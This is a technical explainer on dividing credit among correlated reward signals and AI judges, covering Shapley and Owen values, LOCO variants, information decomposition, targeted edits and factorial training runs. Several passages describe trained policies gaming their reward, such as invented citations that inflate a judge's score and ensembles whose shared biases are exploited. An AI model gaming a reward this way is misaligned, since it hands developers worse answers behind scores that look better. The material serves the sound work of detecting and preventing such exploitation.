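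Even when the shifts add exactly, whether two identical sources look redundant or indispensable can depend entirely on the base model. Suppose a prompt has a good answer and a bad one, v is 1 if the model favours the good one and 0 otherwise, and each source shifts the log-odds toward the good answer by 2. If the base model favours the bad answer by 1, either source is enough, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. If the base model favours the bad answer by 3, both sources are needed, so each has a leave-one-out value of 1. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each source in both cases.

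The same algebra applies to reward signals in one idealised setting, where training maximises the sum of the rewards minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The optimal policy's probability for each response is then the base model's probability times exp(total reward / β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The log-probability shifts from the separate rewards add, so a cloned reward counts twice, as in the plain sum H + 2C + S. We can't rely on this shortcut for most of the training runs described here, because ReFIne and the tool-calling experiments used no such penalty and GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt.

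### Predictive value and training value

Unlike a regression on existing responses, training produces new ones and makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well by mistake.

Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick, such as confident but invented citations, that makes the helpfulness judge overrate it by 3 points, where a point is one standard deviation of the outcome. These responses are 2 points worse than the regression predicts from their scores. Adding a detector for the trick raises R-squared by only about 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, so most analysts would drop the detector.

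Now we train on the judge alone, with the penalty just described and β = 0.5. A reward that is 3 points higher multiplies a response's odds by e⁶, or about 400, so the trick goes from 0.1% of responses to about 29%. If each response that uses the trick is 2 points worse than an honest one, average quality falls by almost 0.6. If we add the detector to the reward and subtract 3 points from every flagged response, the trick stays at 0.1%. The detector barely improved prediction because the failure it catches was rare in the data, and the failure was rare because no policy had yet been trained to exploit it.

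This is a reason to measure predictive value again on responses from a trained policy. If a signal adds little to R-squared on the base model's responses but a lot on the trained policy's, it probably detects something that the other signals reward by mistake.

A judge can also predict quality well but give GRPO nothing to learn from, because its scores differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training. Its measures include how often two answers to the same prompt receive identical scores, and how often all eight answers in a group do. Both take little compute and don't require a training run.

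Two signals with the same accuracy can also differ in the kind of mistakes they make. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied which of an AI judge's errors a policy picks up in training. The errors that generalised were structured ones, in which the judge wrongly rejected a whole kind of correct answer. The trained model then did not give answers of that kind, even when it was capable of producing them. Scattered errors on unrelated questions give a policy no such pattern to learn. R-squared doesn't distinguish structured errors from scattered ones, because it measures the size of errors and not whether a policy could learn them.

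### What happened when developers trained on several judges

Reward ensembles, which combine several reward models into one reward, provide the clearest tests of whether additional judges protect a policy. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of the early experiments from 2023, work by Coste and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles often reduce the exploitation of reward errors. *Helping or Herding?* also found that policies could still exploit failures shared by every reward model in the ensemble.

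*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of both findings. When the reward models' errors average out to zero, the quality of a policy trained on their mean approaches the best achievable as models are added, and the gap is proportional to one over the square root of the number of models. When the models share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best for the biased reward. Similarly, R-squared in our example never rises above 0.40, no matter how many judges like H and C we average.

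*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy directly against a panel of four language models from four different families, a more varied panel than many developers would use. The models judged each solution to a mathematics problem, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

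This is strong evidence that varied judges are not enough, though it doesn't prove that all four shared an error. One of the judges was the model being trained, apparently the only one not frozen, so training may have changed that judge as well as the solutions. The experiment also shows that v depends on when training stops. An ablation that ends while accuracy is still improving would miss any signal that mainly helps by delaying the later decline.

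A judge that catches an exploit may still fail to stop it if the developer averages the judges' scores. Suppose three judges overrate a bad answer by 3 points and a fourth underrates it by 3. The average is still 1.5 points too high, so the policy learns to write such answers, and removing the fourth judge would appear to change little. If the reward is instead the lowest of the four scores, the answer scores 3 points below its true quality, and the fourth judge is indispensable. But under that rule, a false alarm from any one judge penalises a good answer. A signal's value in training therefore depends on both what it detects and how the developer combines it with the others.

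## Pulling correlated signals apart

The methods so far give different results for H and C mainly because of how they assign the 0.341 of R-squared that the two judges share. Leave-one-out gives it to neither judge, and the Shapley value splits it in half. The scores give no reason to prefer either choice. A developer can ask a question that doesn't depend on the split, change the measure or the signals, or collect data that separate the two judges.

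### Crediting groups before their members

The easiest remedy is to treat H and C as one signal. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and dominance analysis then all rank the combined judges (0.379) above the safety checker (0.16), but they no longer show how H and C compare with each other.

The Owen value, which dates from 1977, divides credit between groups and then within them. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which the members of each group enter one directly after another. In the formula given by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, each marginal contribution has the weight

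[ |T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ].

Here m is the number of groups, T is the set of other groups that have already entered, g is the size of the signal's own group, and K is the set of other signals in that group that have already entered. Each bracket is an ordinary Shapley weight, one for groups and one for members.

If we put H and C in one group and S in another, the judges still get 0.189 each. The grouping changes the result once we add an exact copy of C.

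| Signals grouped together | H | C | Copy of C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| C and its copy | 0.189 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.160 |
| H, C and the copy | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| H and C only | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.180 | 0.160 |

Grouping C with its copy returns H's credit to 0.189, and adding more copies to that group would not change it. If we also put H in the group, the copies dilute H's credit again. In the last row, the copy gets almost twice as much credit as C because the copy is in a group by itself, even though the two give every response the same score.

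Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across different groupings, since each grouping creates a new game. They add that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several are important individually. Developers should therefore choose the groups before computing any credit, using facts other than the scores, such as which signals share a rater or a base model. One AI judge's ratings on ten safety rules are an obvious group.

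Grouping also reduces the computation. With ten signals in groups of four, three and three, the Owen value needs v for 111 sets, while the Shapley value needs it for 1,023. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* mentions an extension to groups within groups, the Winter value, which could handle a family of judges where one judge has several prompts. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that the Owen value equals the Shapley value if every group has one member, so all the protection against copies comes from the grouping.

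### Reporting the shared part

A developer can report the shared part separately instead of dividing it among the signals. Statisticians call this commonality analysis. For H and C, 0.019 is unique to H, 0.019 is unique to C, and 0.341 is shared, for a total of 0.379. The safety checker's unique part is 0.16.

Copied signals distort commonality analysis very little. If we add a copy of C, H still has a unique part of 0.019, and all three judges share 0.341. Only C and its copy share the 0.019 that was unique to C. However, commonality analysis doesn't rank the signals, and the number of parts grows quickly, from three for two signals to 1,023 for ten.

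A suppressor makes the shared part negative. For H and the verbosity detector V, the shared part is 0.36 + 0 − 0.5625 = −0.2025, which can't be an amount of information both signals carry.

This happens in real data too. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* predicted people's scores on an emotion recognition test from intelligence, visual sensitivity and gender. About 23% of the explained variance was unique to intelligence, 14% was unique to visual sensitivity, and the two shared another 14%. Every shared part that involved gender was negative. Since all the parts sum to 100%, gender accounts for the remaining 48% when it is the only predictor, and it adds more than that when it is added after the other two.

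Xiang (2025) argues from a small example of suppression that explained variance is not a fixed quantity that we can divide among predictors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes an equivalent case. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an equally variable bias toward length, and a second score measures only length. The judge's score explains half of the variance in quality and the length score explains none, but subtracting the length score from the judge's score recovers quality exactly. The shared part, which is the sum of what each score explains alone minus what they explain together, is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

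### Separating redundancy from synergy

The shared part equals redundancy minus synergy, where synergy is information that the signals provide only in combination. A shared part of zero could mean that redundancy and synergy are both absent or that they cancel.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure the two separately. It usually replaces R-squared with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) illustrates it with an outcome made of three coin flips. Source A contains the first two flips and an encrypted version of the third. Source B contains the second flip and the key to the encryption. The first flip is one bit unique to A, the second is one redundant bit, and the third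 is one synergistic bit, because neither the encrypted flip nor the key reveals anything about it alone.

For two signals, the decomposition has to satisfy three equations:

- information from H = redundant + unique to H
- information from C = redundant + unique to C
- information from both = redundant + unique to H + unique to C + synergistic.

There are four unknowns, so we need to define one of them before we can calculate the rest. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014) shows that several definitions lead to the same rule when the signals and a single outcome are jointly normal. Redundancy is then the smaller of the amounts of information the two signals each provide alone, so the weaker signal never has unique information. The table applies this minimum rule to R-squared and compares it with commonality analysis.

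| Pair | Method | Unique to H | Unique to the other signal | Shared or redundant | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and C | commonality | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.341 | – |
| H and C | minimum rule | 0 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.019 |
| H and V | commonality | 0.5625 | 0.2025 | −0.2025 | – |
| H and V | minimum rule | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| H and S | commonality | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0 | – |
| H and S | minimum rule | 0.200 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

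The rule describes H and V sensibly, since V contributes only in combination with H. But it treats H and S oddly. Their scores are uncorrelated and their contributions simply add, yet the rule assigns no unique information to S and counts S's 0.16 as both redundancy and synergy.

Dutta and colleagues explain that one of the definitions behind the rule requires a signal with unique information to be the better predictor in some situation. H alone always predicts at least as well as S alone, so S has no unique information in that sense. The rule therefore suits a developer who will keep only one signal, but it would mislead one who already has H and wants to know whether to add S.

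Measuring in bits instead of R-squared also changes the result. H and S together provide 0.08 bits more than the sum of their separate amounts, although their R-squared values add exactly. Barrett attributes such gaps to the logarithm in mutual information and suggests that reduction in variance may be the better measure for normal variables.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. Critics quickly rejected Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy, partly because of how it handles two independent coin flips. When each source contains one flip and the outcome is the pair, the measure finds one bit of redundancy, although neither source reveals anything about the other. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several measures on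 a single example. Some count everything each source provides alone as redundant, others find no redundancy, and one gives a negative amount.

Some of these conflicts can't be resolved. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that three ordinary properties of information can't all hold in such a decomposition. The first is that no part is negative. The second, the chain rule, is that the redundancy about two outcomes equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known. The third is that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing. The proof needs only a weak form of the third property, that swapping the order of the two outcomes changes nothing, so it applies directly when a developer measures correctness and harmlessness together.

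Commonality analysis is the safer default for training signals because it calculates its components from R-squared and doesn't depend on a disputed definition. A developer who reports a synergy value should state which definition of synergy they used.

### Correcting the measure for correlation

Another approach is to ask how important a signal would be if the others didn't overlap with it. Plain LOCO multiplies a signal's squared coefficient by the part of its variance that the other signals don't predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman remove the second factor by dividing by it:

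normalised LOCO = leave-one-out value / variance of (X − X̂).

For H, this gives 0.01895/0.19 = 0.0997, and C gets the same. The safety checker stays at 0.16/1 = 0.16. In a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient, so the correction raises the judges' values fivefold but leaves them below the safety checker's.

The correction doesn't return H to 0.36, because H's coefficient of 0.316 also depends on C being in the regression. Without C, it would be 0.6. The correction also gives a lot of credit to suppressors. V gets 0.316 and H gets 0.879, although together they explain only 0.5625. In the example with a judge and a length score, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so the length score gets as much credit as the judge's score even though it measures only length.

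Normalised LOCO can still depend on correlation when the outcome isn't a weighted sum of the signals. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, therefore define a decorrelated version, which asks what LOCO would be if the signal were independent of the others but predictions still depended on the scores in the same way. Writing w for the signal's score, z for the other scores and μ(w, z) for the best prediction from all of them, their later paper gives it as

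decorrelated LOCO = average of [μ(w, z) − μ₀(z)]² / variance of w,

where μ₀(z) is the average of μ(w, z) over all values of w, and the outer average draws w and z independently. In practice, we fit the prediction function, combine H's score from one response with C's and S's scores from another, and measure how much the predictions change with H's score. Our example is linear, so the answer is again 0.0997 for H and 0.16 for S.

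However, many of these combinations rarely occur. If the judges' scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9, they differ by more than one standard deviation on only 2.5% of responses, but such combinations get 48% of the weight in the decorrelated average. The result then depends heavily on predictions that we have little data to check. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, a second predictor was almost a fixed function of the first, so most combinations had no data nearby, and the decorrelated estimate for the first predictor came out far too low.

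Estimation errors also do more harm in the decorrelated version. Bias grows in proportion to the error in the fitted prediction function, whereas in plain LOCO it grows with the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 contributes something like 0.1 instead of 0.01. This bias can be corrected in principle, but the correction requires an estimate of how common each combination of scores is, and that estimate is worst when the correlation is strong. Verdinelli and Wasserman call decorrelation "a Faustian bargain" and recommend the normalised version instead.

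Their 2021 paper offers two ways to handle the missing data. The first assumes that the signal's coefficient stays the same whatever the other scores are. This rules out interactions and again gives H 0.0997. The second, which they call somewhat ad hoc, drops every signal whose correlation with H is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and computes plain LOCO with the rest. That removes C and gives H 0.36, more than three times the first method's value.

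If one signal is an exact copy of another, no amount of data can separate their effects. For example, if C and its copy are the only signals, coefficients of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 10 and −9.4 all produce identical predictions. Normalised LOCO becomes 0/0, and a confidence interval for the decorrelated version would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman think the infinitely wide interval is the right answer, because reporting that the importance is unknown is less misleading than reporting a share close to zero. The effects of near-copies can be separated, but this takes more data. At a correlation of 0.9, estimating a coefficient to a given precision takes about five times as many responses as with uncorrelated signals, and at 0.99 about 50 times as many.

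### Subtracting one signal from another

Developers can also remove the overlap from the signals themselves. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did this in ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and chooses weights for combining the ratings. The weights can't be negative, and most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so any combination would have favored long answers. ArmoRM therefore adjusts each rating before combining them:

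adjusted rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating.

Each rating has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, the dataset of scored responses. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same base. The two models also differ in their ratings and in how they combine them, so these scores don't show how much the subtraction helped.

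H and V have a correlation of 0.6, so λ is 0.6, and H − 0.6V alone explains 0.5625 of the variance, as much as H and V do in a joint regression. But λ depends only on the correlation between the ratings, not on a trusted outcome, which is right when verbosity is uncorrelated with quality. If longer answers are somewhat better, and V correlates at 0.3 with the outcome, subtracting 0.6V lowers H's R-squared from 0.36 to 0.276. The best multiple to subtract would then be 0.14, which raises it to 0.366.

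The order of subtraction determines which signal keeps the shared part. If we subtract 0.9H from C, H still explains 0.36 and the remainder of C explains 0.019. If we subtract 0.9C from H, the values swap. Adding signals one at a time has the same order problem, but here the choice changes the reward. ArmoRM's rule assigns everything a rating shares with verbosity to verbosity, which makes sense only if the developer has already decided not to reward length.

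Subtracting 0.9 times each judge's score from the other's doesn't avoid the choice. The two remainders, H − 0.9C and C − 0.9H, add up to 0.1H + 0.1C, so a reward that sums them ranks answers exactly as H + C does.

Noise in the subtracted signal causes another problem. *Bind Recovery of Sparse Factor Structures by Signal Cancellation* (2024) considers three variables with a common factor and separate noise. Suppose two judges' scores and a length score each get half their variance from length and half from unrelated noise. The judges' scores correlate at 0.5. After we subtract the best-fitting multiple of the length score from both, they still correlate at 0.33. Half of that comes from length that the subtraction didn't remove, and half comes from the length score's own noise, which is now in both judges' scores. A judge's score can therefore have zero correlation with measured length and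 still be biased toward length.

### Collecting answers on which the signals disagree

All the remedies so far reuse the same responses. New responses can provide information that the old ones lack, and the most useful are those that H and C score differently.

Judges' scores usually cost much less than trusted labels, so a developer can score a large pool of answers and collect labels only where the judges disagree. If the scores are normally distributed, about 16,000 answers would contain 400 on which H and C differ by more than one standard deviation. Labelling 400 random answers would estimate the difference between the judges' coefficients with a standard error of about 0.15. Labelling the 400 disagreements instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.06, which would take around 2,700 random labels to match.

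H and C correlate at only 0.47 among the selected answers, so an R-squared or Shapley value computed on them would describe this artificial set rather than ordinary answers. If the linear model is right, the coefficients are the same for ordinary answers, so we can estimate them on the disagreements and then compute R-squared on an ordinary sample. But the model may well be wrong for unusual answers, which are often the ones that judges disagree about. Selecting disagreements also leaves out answers that both judges overrate, so the set can show which judge is right more often but not how often both are wrong.

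Targeted pairs can reveal some of those shared mistakes. To make each pair, a developer changes one quality of an answer, for example by inserting a factual error, making the tone curt or adding padding. Suppose the average score changes, in standard deviations, are as follows.

| Edit to the answer | Change in H | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| insert a factual error | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| make the tone curt | −0.8 | −0.1 |
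| add empty padding | +0.5 | +0.4 |

These invented figures would show that the judges respond to different qualities, which usually occur together in ordinary answers. They would also show that both judges are biased toward length. We can't detect that bias from the ordinary scores, but we can here because we know that the padding added nothing.

The evidence depends on the quality of the edits, because inserting an error may also make an answer less fluent. A developer also has to think of a bias before testing for it. Pairs don't show how often a policy's answers differ in each way, so we can't turn these changes into shares of R-squared.

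### Varying the rewards across training runs

When the question is about training, the developer can control the rewards directly. In a factorial design, the developer turns each signal on or off and runs training with every combination. Even if H's and C's scores correlate at 0.9, whether a run uses H is unrelated to whether it uses C.

Suppose we always train with S and switch H and C on or off. For simplicity, let the outcomes equal the R-squared values in the running example.

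| | C off | C on |
|---|---|---|
| H off | 0.160 | 0.520 |
| H on | 0.520 | 0.539 |

H's main effect is its average effect over both settings of C, (0.36 + 0.019)/2 = 0.189. The interaction is the change in H's effect when we switch C on, 0.019 − 0.36 = −0.341, which is the redundancy with its sign reversed. A positive interaction would mean that each signal has a larger effect when the other is on, as with H and V. When the design covers every combination of signals, a signal's main effect equals its Banzhaf value, because both average the signal's effect over every set of the other signals with equal weight.

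Each run contributes to both main effects. With two runs per combination and a standard deviation of 0.02 between repeated runs, the standard error is 0.014 for a main effect and 0.028 for the interaction. Eight runs would therefore easily be enough to detect that the judges are substitutes. They would not be enough to establish H's leave-one-out value of 0.019, because that value is the difference between two combinations and has a standard error of 0.02.

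The number of combinations doubles with every signal, but running only some of them can misestimate a signal's effect. A standard half design for three signals trains on H alone, C alone, S alone and all three together. Each signal is included in two of the four runs, and the inclusion of one is uncorrelated with the inclusion of any other. The outcomes are 0.36, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.539. S adds 0.16 to every set of the other signals, but its estimated effect is the average of the two runs with S minus the average of the two without it, 0.349 − 0.36 = −0.011.

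The design can't distinguish S's effect from the interaction between H and C. The only run that includes both judges also includes S, so their redundancy lowers the estimate of S's effect. Such designs are reliable when interactions are small, but correlated signals are likely to have large ones. A developer who wants to use fewer runs should at least test every combination of the signals that overlap most.

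With many signals, the developer can draw each signal's weight at random for every run and then regress the outcome on the weights. This also avoids removing a signal completely, which would change the balance among the rest. But it measures the effect of changing a signal's weight, which can differ from the effect of removing the signal. If we add H, C and S, keep the weights of C and S at 1, and change only H's weight, the total's squared correlation with the outcome is 0.500 at a weight of 0, 0.537 at 0.5, 0.533 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.5. Starting from a weight of 1, removing H lowers the correlation, and so does giving it more weight. A straight line fitted to weights between 0.5 and 1.5 would make H look harmful, so the analysis should allow for curves as well as interactions, and both require more runs.

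### Correlations that change during training

A correlation measured before training describes the answers that the untrained policy writes. Training favors answers with a high total reward, and this selection alone changes the correlation. If we keep only the top tenth of answers by H + C, the correlation between the judges falls from 0.9 to about 0.53, because the remaining answers differ much less in what the judges have in common. If we select on H + S instead, which were uncorrelated, their correlation becomes about −0.71, because among answers with similarly high totals, one with a lower helpfulness score usually has a higher safety score.

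Training can also make a rare trick common, as in the earlier example of invented citations. Suppose 30% of the trained policy's answers use a trick that raises H's score by 3 points and lowers C's by 1, and the scores otherwise vary as before. The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.14. C looked like a near-copy of H before training, but now it detects the trick. If the trick instead raises both scores by 3 points, the correlation rises to 0.97 because both judges make the same mistake.

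A disagreement set from the original policy can go out of date for the same reason, so it helps to score new answers at several points during training and label some of the new disagreements. A factorial experiment makes this easier because it produces a policy for each combination of rewards. The developer can compare answers from the policies trained with and without C, and label those that H scores highly but C does not.
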